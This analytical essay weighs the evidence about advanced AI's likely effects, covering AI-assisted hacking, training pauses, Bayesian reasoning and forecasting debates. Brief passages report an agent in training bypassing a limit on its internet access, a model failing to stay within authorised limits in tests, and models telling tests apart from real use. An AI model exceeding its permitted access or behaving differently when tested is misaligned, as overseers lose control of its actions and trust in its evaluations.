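A fix protects only the people who install it. Punto Informatico's *Windows 11* reports that many companies take more than a month to install Microsoft's updates, and that attackers study each update to learn what it repairs. AI speeds up this study, so a fix can briefly increase the danger for those who delay. Rushing updates can also do harm. TechRadar describes it as the likely cause of a series of outages in the autumn that affected banks and American air traffic control.

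AI companies have tried to give defenders a head start. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to about 50 partners, mostly organisations whose software many others rely on, and said in May that no company had safeguards strong enough for a public release. A delay like this helps only until attackers get a similar model. Punto Informatico points out that criminals can use increasingly powerful Chinese models that anyone can download.

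If attackers and defenders both get better AI, neither may gain much over the other, as in other zero-sum contests. Attackers have the advantage for now because finding a flaw now takes little effort, while repairing it is still slow. Defenders could gain the advantage later because each repair permanently removes a flaw, provided that programmers and their AI tools don't add new ones just as fast.

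### Pauses, lawsuits and inquiries

The breaches also changed what AI companies did. In August OpenAI announced it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it didn't start its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, after an agent in training bypassed a limit on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and use of tools for its most capable models. Later that month The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

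These decisions had real costs, but they are poor measures of what AI can do. A company pauses because of what it fears might happen, and how long it pauses also depends on its caution, its lawyers and its competitors. It may pause over a false alarm, or continue because it hasn't noticed a dangerous ability. The pauses are better evidence about human control, since people at OpenAI still decided when to stop and restart training.

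The same is true when governments take precautions. On 21 October several European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find old flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The flaws were real, so AI's ability contributed to the disruption. But officials chose how many sites to close and for how long, and the closures would have affected the public in the same way even if no attacker had ever learned of the flaws.

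Official inquiries are even further removed from the ability. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation. On 30 September an official at the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. News reports linked that inquiry with the summer's breaches, but according to Axios it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, so the disclosure can't have prompted it.

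## What evidence would justify extrapolating to advanced AI

Many things besides a system's ability can lead to an official inquiry or a pause in training, and the same is true of most large effects. A case supports a general claim about advanced AI only if we can rule out the other causes and have some reason to expect similar results elsewhere. Six tests help to judge how far a case does this:

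1. Comparator: we know which people the system outperforms and what tools they had. Somebody can check the claim "better than superforecasters working alone in 2024", but not "better than people".
2. Open environment: nobody has listed the possible moves in advance, and other people can react, refuse or change the rules.
3. Counterfactual: we can compare the outcome with what would have happened otherwise, preferably by using a control group.
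4. Credit: a less able system with the same money, access and number of copies would have achieved much less. The Binance theft, which relied on an AI tool's access inside the company, probably fails this test.
5. Persistence: the advantage lasts after rivals, victims and regulators have had time to respond. The Medallion fund has kept its advantage for decades, while the Kalshi trader's easy money ran out in less than a year.
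6. Transfer: the same system, or the same kind of ability, has similar effects in unrelated domains.

Many arguments for catastrophe assume that a more intelligent AI would find ways to gain power it didn't start with. Testing that assumption requires separating the effects of intelligence from the effects of resources, as the credit test does. The test is stricter than some other purposes require. A company attacked by a thousand cheap AI agents suffers the same damage whether they succeed through skill or through numbers, and AI, unlike people, can be run as many copies.

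### Go as a worked example

Go easily passes the comparator test, because AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and Ke Jie, two of the best players alive, in formal matches. But Go fails the open-environment test, because a losing player can't call for help, change the rules or refuse to let the program move.

Under the counterfactual test, AlphaGo clearly changed who won at Go. It probably also improved professionals' play, but the main study had no control group. Nobody has documented a large effect outside Go.

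Wins in Go can largely be credited to skill, since both players start with equal resources on the board. More computing power does make a program stronger, but the version of AlphaGo that beat Ke Jie ran on a single machine, with about a twelfth as many specialised chips as the version that beat Lee Sedol. Better methods therefore explain much of the improvement. Professionals have studied Go programs for ten years and still haven't caught up in ordinary play, although attackers who practised against an unchanging program found ways to beat it.

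AlphaGo fails the transfer test because it can only play Go. Its methods transferred better. DeepMind used similar ones to build AlphaZero, which mastered chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) as well as Go. But DeepMind had to train AlphaZero separately for each game, and all three games have fixed rules and clear outcomes.

So Go can't show what a superhuman machine would achieve in an open environment, because AlphaGo never acted in one.

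### How strongly a small effect counts

Some people see the small effects of superhuman Go as evidence that superhuman ability matters little in general. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much weight this deserves. Let L be the view that greater ability generally brings large effects, and S the view that it doesn't. After an observation E,

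new odds of S against L = old odds × P(E if S is true) / P(E if L is true).

Here E is the fact that superhuman Go has had little effect outside the game. Supporters of S would expect this, but so would most supporters of L, since a Go program can only choose where to put a stone. Suppose the probability of E is 0.98 if S is true and 0.9 if L is true. E then shifts the odds toward S by a factor of only 0.98 / 0.9, or about 1.09. Someone who initially thought L and S equally likely would now put L at 48%.

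Adding more games doesn't help much. Ten independent observations of this strength would shift the odds by 2.3 to 1 and reduce L to 30%, but the games aren't independent, because chess, shogi and poker programs have had small effects for much the same reason as Go programs.

Better evidence would come from an observation for which we would expect very different results under L and S. Suppose an investor founds 200 small companies in several industries and gives them all the same money and legal rights. In a random half, the managers follow an AI system's strategy and pay for its computing power out of their budget. Experienced managers run the other half with the software they use today. After five years, when competitors have had time to copy any good ideas, the investor compares what the companies are worth.

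If the AI-led companies were worth several times as much, the result would pass all six tests, at least for business. The probabilities below are illustrative:

| Observation | Probability if L is true | Probability if S is true | Belief in L, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman Go has little effect outside the game | 0.9 | 0.98 | 48% |
| AI-led companies pull far ahead | 0.6 | 0.05 | 92% |
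| AI-led companies don't pull far ahead | 0.4 | 0.95 | 30% |

We would learn much more from either result than we have from Go. But the AI would first have to beat experienced managers in realistic tests of business judgement. Otherwise, a poor result might only mean that it wasn't superhuman. Similarly, AI currently only matches top forecasters, so its results can't show how much superhuman forecasting would achieve.

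The arithmetic also weakens some famous examples of large effects. The fall of Tenochtitlan, for instance, does little to distinguish L from S, because someone who thinks ability has small returns can still expect an army with steel weapons, cavalry and perhaps 100,000 local allies to capture a city.

### From narrow systems to general ones

Even a case that passed every test would come from an existing system, so we would need further assumptions to apply it to advanced AI. One is that results from narrow systems carry over to general ones. Those results may understate what a general system could do, because people still have to do the work that a narrow system can't. This is a reason to be cautious about dismissing large effects.

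But good performance on a test may not carry over even to the same task in ordinary use. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that the medical software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, information a hospital doesn't have when it needs an early warning.

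General systems also have uneven abilities. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count the objects in a picture or recover from basic errors in long tasks. These failures are a reason to be cautious about expecting large effects, since a plan can fail at its weakest step.

### Beyond the observed range

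Data on people can't show what happens far above the human range, and even within it, selection can hide the effect of ability.

Past trends in AI have the same limitation. Genewein and colleagues note that scaling laws, which relate computing power to a model's performance, have predicted performance well over a limited range but have sometimes failed. They estimate that effective compute (computing power adjusted for more efficient software) is growing about tenfold a year. If the true rate were fourfold, a forecast based on their estimate would be 2.5 times too high after one year and almost 10,000 times too high after ten.

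A trend may also give little warning of its end. In a common model of growth that levels off at a ceiling K,

growth rate = r × (1 − A/K),

where A is the current level and r is the growth rate without a ceiling. When A is 1% of K, growth is only 1% slower than it would be with no ceiling at all, which is far too small a difference to detect in noisy data. At half of K, growth has halved. Steady progress so far is therefore compatible with a ceiling a hundred times higher than today's level or a million times higher. Genewein and colleagues expect obstacles to slow self-improving AI at some point but say that nobody knows when.

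Forecasts of AI's effects require two more steps, from computing power to capability and from capability to events in the world. Kokotajlo's record suggests that the last step is especially hard. In 2021 he published a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, but say his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has acknowledged. He is only one forecaster, but his record is a good reason not to treat a forecast of capability as a forecast of effects.

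Ignorance about the range beyond our data favours both kinds of caution, since a trend could bend either way.

### Thresholds below which nothing shows

Some effects may appear only after a system passes a certain level of ability. Suppose that a project has 100 steps and that a mistake at any of them ruins it:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the project |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
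| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

If a project has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, raising a system's accuracy on each step from 90% to 95% halves its mistakes, but it still almost never finishes. Raising accuracy from 95% to 99% makes it about 60 times as likely to finish. In reality, a system could correct some of its mistakes, so the change would usually be less sudden. But somebody who watched only for finished projects might see almost none for years and then see many.

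Thresholds are therefore a strong reason not to dismiss the possibility of large effects just because none have appeared. Testing may not reveal that a system is close to a threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so developers might miss a dangerous ability before release.

Supporters of this argument can excuse any failed prediction by saying that the threshold is a little higher. They should therefore state in advance where they think it lies and how anyone could tell that a system had crossed it.

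Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen helped write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will be a normal technology until there is "strong AGI", meaning systems that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best people, while being faster and cheaper. If they are right, we should expect bottlenecks and slow adoption before that point, so today's modest effects are only weak evidence against their scenario.

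### The choice of reference class

Freitas-Groff defends using reference classes by citing a 1993 paper by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo. They concluded that estimates based on a set of similar events are much more likely to be realistic than estimates based on the details of a single case. But superhuman AI has no obvious set of similar events, and Freitas-Groff's own estimates of the chance of human extinction differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

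Critics call these arguments "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep answering with another comparison. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. This helps people understand why they disagree, but it can't settle the disagreement.

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that AI risk has no useful reference class, and that estimates of its probability are therefore only personal judgements. Yet they rely on a reference class themselves when they expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and computers did. These views may be consistent, because many technologies have spread through economies, while no one has observed an AI catastrophe. But Narayanan and Kapoor and their opponents disagree about whether superhuman AI will behave like electricity.

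The history of earlier technologies gives us reason to be cautious about predicting sudden, large effects from advanced AI, but the rise of humans gives us reason not to dismiss them. To decide which comparison fits better, we would need to know what caused the outcome in each case. For example, if humans came to dominate other species mainly through culture, their rise would be most relevant to AI systems that can accumulate and share what they learn.

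### How sure we need to be before acting

A person can reasonably prepare for something they think is unlikely, as most people who insure their homes against fire do. Suppose that a policy does B units of good if advanced AI turns out to be very dangerous and H units of harm if it doesn't. If p is the probability of danger, the policy is worthwhile when

p > H / (B + H).

With B at 99 and H at 1, the policy is worthwhile whenever p is above 1%. If H rises to 33, p has to be above 25%. If the policy does no harm even when AI is safe, any probability above zero is enough. How strong the evidence must be therefore depends on the policy, and requiring proof before any action is usually too strict.

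Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may become committed to measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected against serious harm. For example, the public learned of the first of Anthropic's 2026 breaches about three months late.

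The case for acting before there is proof is strongest where harm could be permanent or spread faster than governments can respond. Bengio and colleagues describe this dilemma without recommending particular policies. In July 2026, however, more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates urged governments and businesses to prepare immediately for a change that could be larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution, according to CMS's *'We Must Act Now'* (2026). Their statement, which is only four sentences long according to Görgen's *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (2026), is better evidence of how seriously these experts take the possibility than of how likely such a change is.

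### The case for resilience first

Narayanan and Kapoor object to weighing costs and benefits with the formula above because nobody has a reliable figure for p. B and H are also uncertain, and a policy meant to reduce the danger could increase it. Their main example of such a policy is nonproliferation, or limiting who can obtain powerful AI. They argue that it would concentrate power in a few companies and leave many products dependent on the same models, so a single flaw could affect them all. They think that if AI is a normal technology, such drastic measures will make its real risks worse.

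Narayanan and Kapoor would start by reducing uncertainty. Governments could fund research into how criminals actually use AI, require companies to report failures, and tell researchers which kinds of evidence would help them make decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor compare catastrophic misalignment (an AI system causing disaster by pursuing aims nobody intended) with the asteroid 2024 YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the question. They believe research could similarly show whether the risk from misaligned AI is real.

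This is a good argument for better measurement but a weaker one for waiting. Astronomers knew the date of a possible impact and had seven years to measure. Nobody knows when an AI disaster might happen, and decisive evidence might come only when it does.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, the ability to withstand shocks and limit the damage, without waiting for the research. They propose measures that would help in any future, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and better defences against cyberattacks. In the formula, H is small for these measures, so people with very different estimates of p can support them.

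They also favour policies that promote competition, including releasing models that anyone can download, though they admit this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so this policy isn't safe in every future.

*AI 2027* nevertheless agrees with them on a good deal of policy. In Asterisk, both sides support independent audits and required disclosure of safety measures, oppose giving today's AI control over critical systems, and want governments to watch for rapid, secret improvement in AI inside companies. *AI Preparedness*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also looks for policies that suit different expectations about AI, but considers a wider range. It identifies 20 policy options for Europe that it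 expects to work well in all five of its scenarios, from an arms race between the United States and China to international cooperation. The options may still fail in a future that none of the scenarios covers.

### What each side says would change its mind

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if companies develop and deploy strong AGI by 2035, which is the clearest condition they give. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each system helps to build a better one. Their two predictions about forecasting and persuasion could test their view sooner.

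The condition about strong AGI would be hard to apply. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology that the concept of AGI is so imprecise that people might not know whether someone had built it, even afterwards. If they are right, it could be unclear whether their view had failed. The evidence would also come too late to help anyone prepare. Self-improvement might give an earlier warning, but it is a matter of degree. Claude already leads part of Anthropic's research by the company's measure, while Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation suggests that self-improvement can't yet sustain itself.

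Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a new model, whether disappointing or a breakthrough, should change anyone's mind about their view. This is reasonable, because they expect capabilities to keep improving and predict only that the effects will be slow. Evidence against their view would have to come from how quickly people use new abilities and what happens as a result. They planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares AI agents, into a warning system for when agents become capable of transforming a field. If agents reached that level and hospitals, courts and factories changed within months, that would be strong evidence against their theory. They acknowledge that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

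The joint essay in Asterisk gives no equivalent condition for *AI 2027*, but Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, have already moved their dates later. When it came out in April 2025, their median estimates for the arrival of strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031. By the time of the joint essay, the estimates were 2030, 2035 and 2033. They would presumably have to change more than their dates if a company fully automated its AI research and progress didn't speed up, because the scenario depends on that acceleration.

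Little evidence separates the two sides because they agree so much about the next few years. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, the two sides looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Both thought AI might soon match experts on most existing benchmarks but might still fail to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They also expected AI wouldn't discover new science independently by early 2029. The mathematical proofs of 2026 put that expectation in doubt, although people chose many of the problems. If the expectation is wrong, that would count against both sides and wouldn't show which has the better theory.

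Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had similar difficulty in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put the probability at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. By Bayes' rule, evidence that moved the sceptics to 20% would have to be about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe was coming as if it wasn't. The participants searched for the questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their beliefs the most. One of the best they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.
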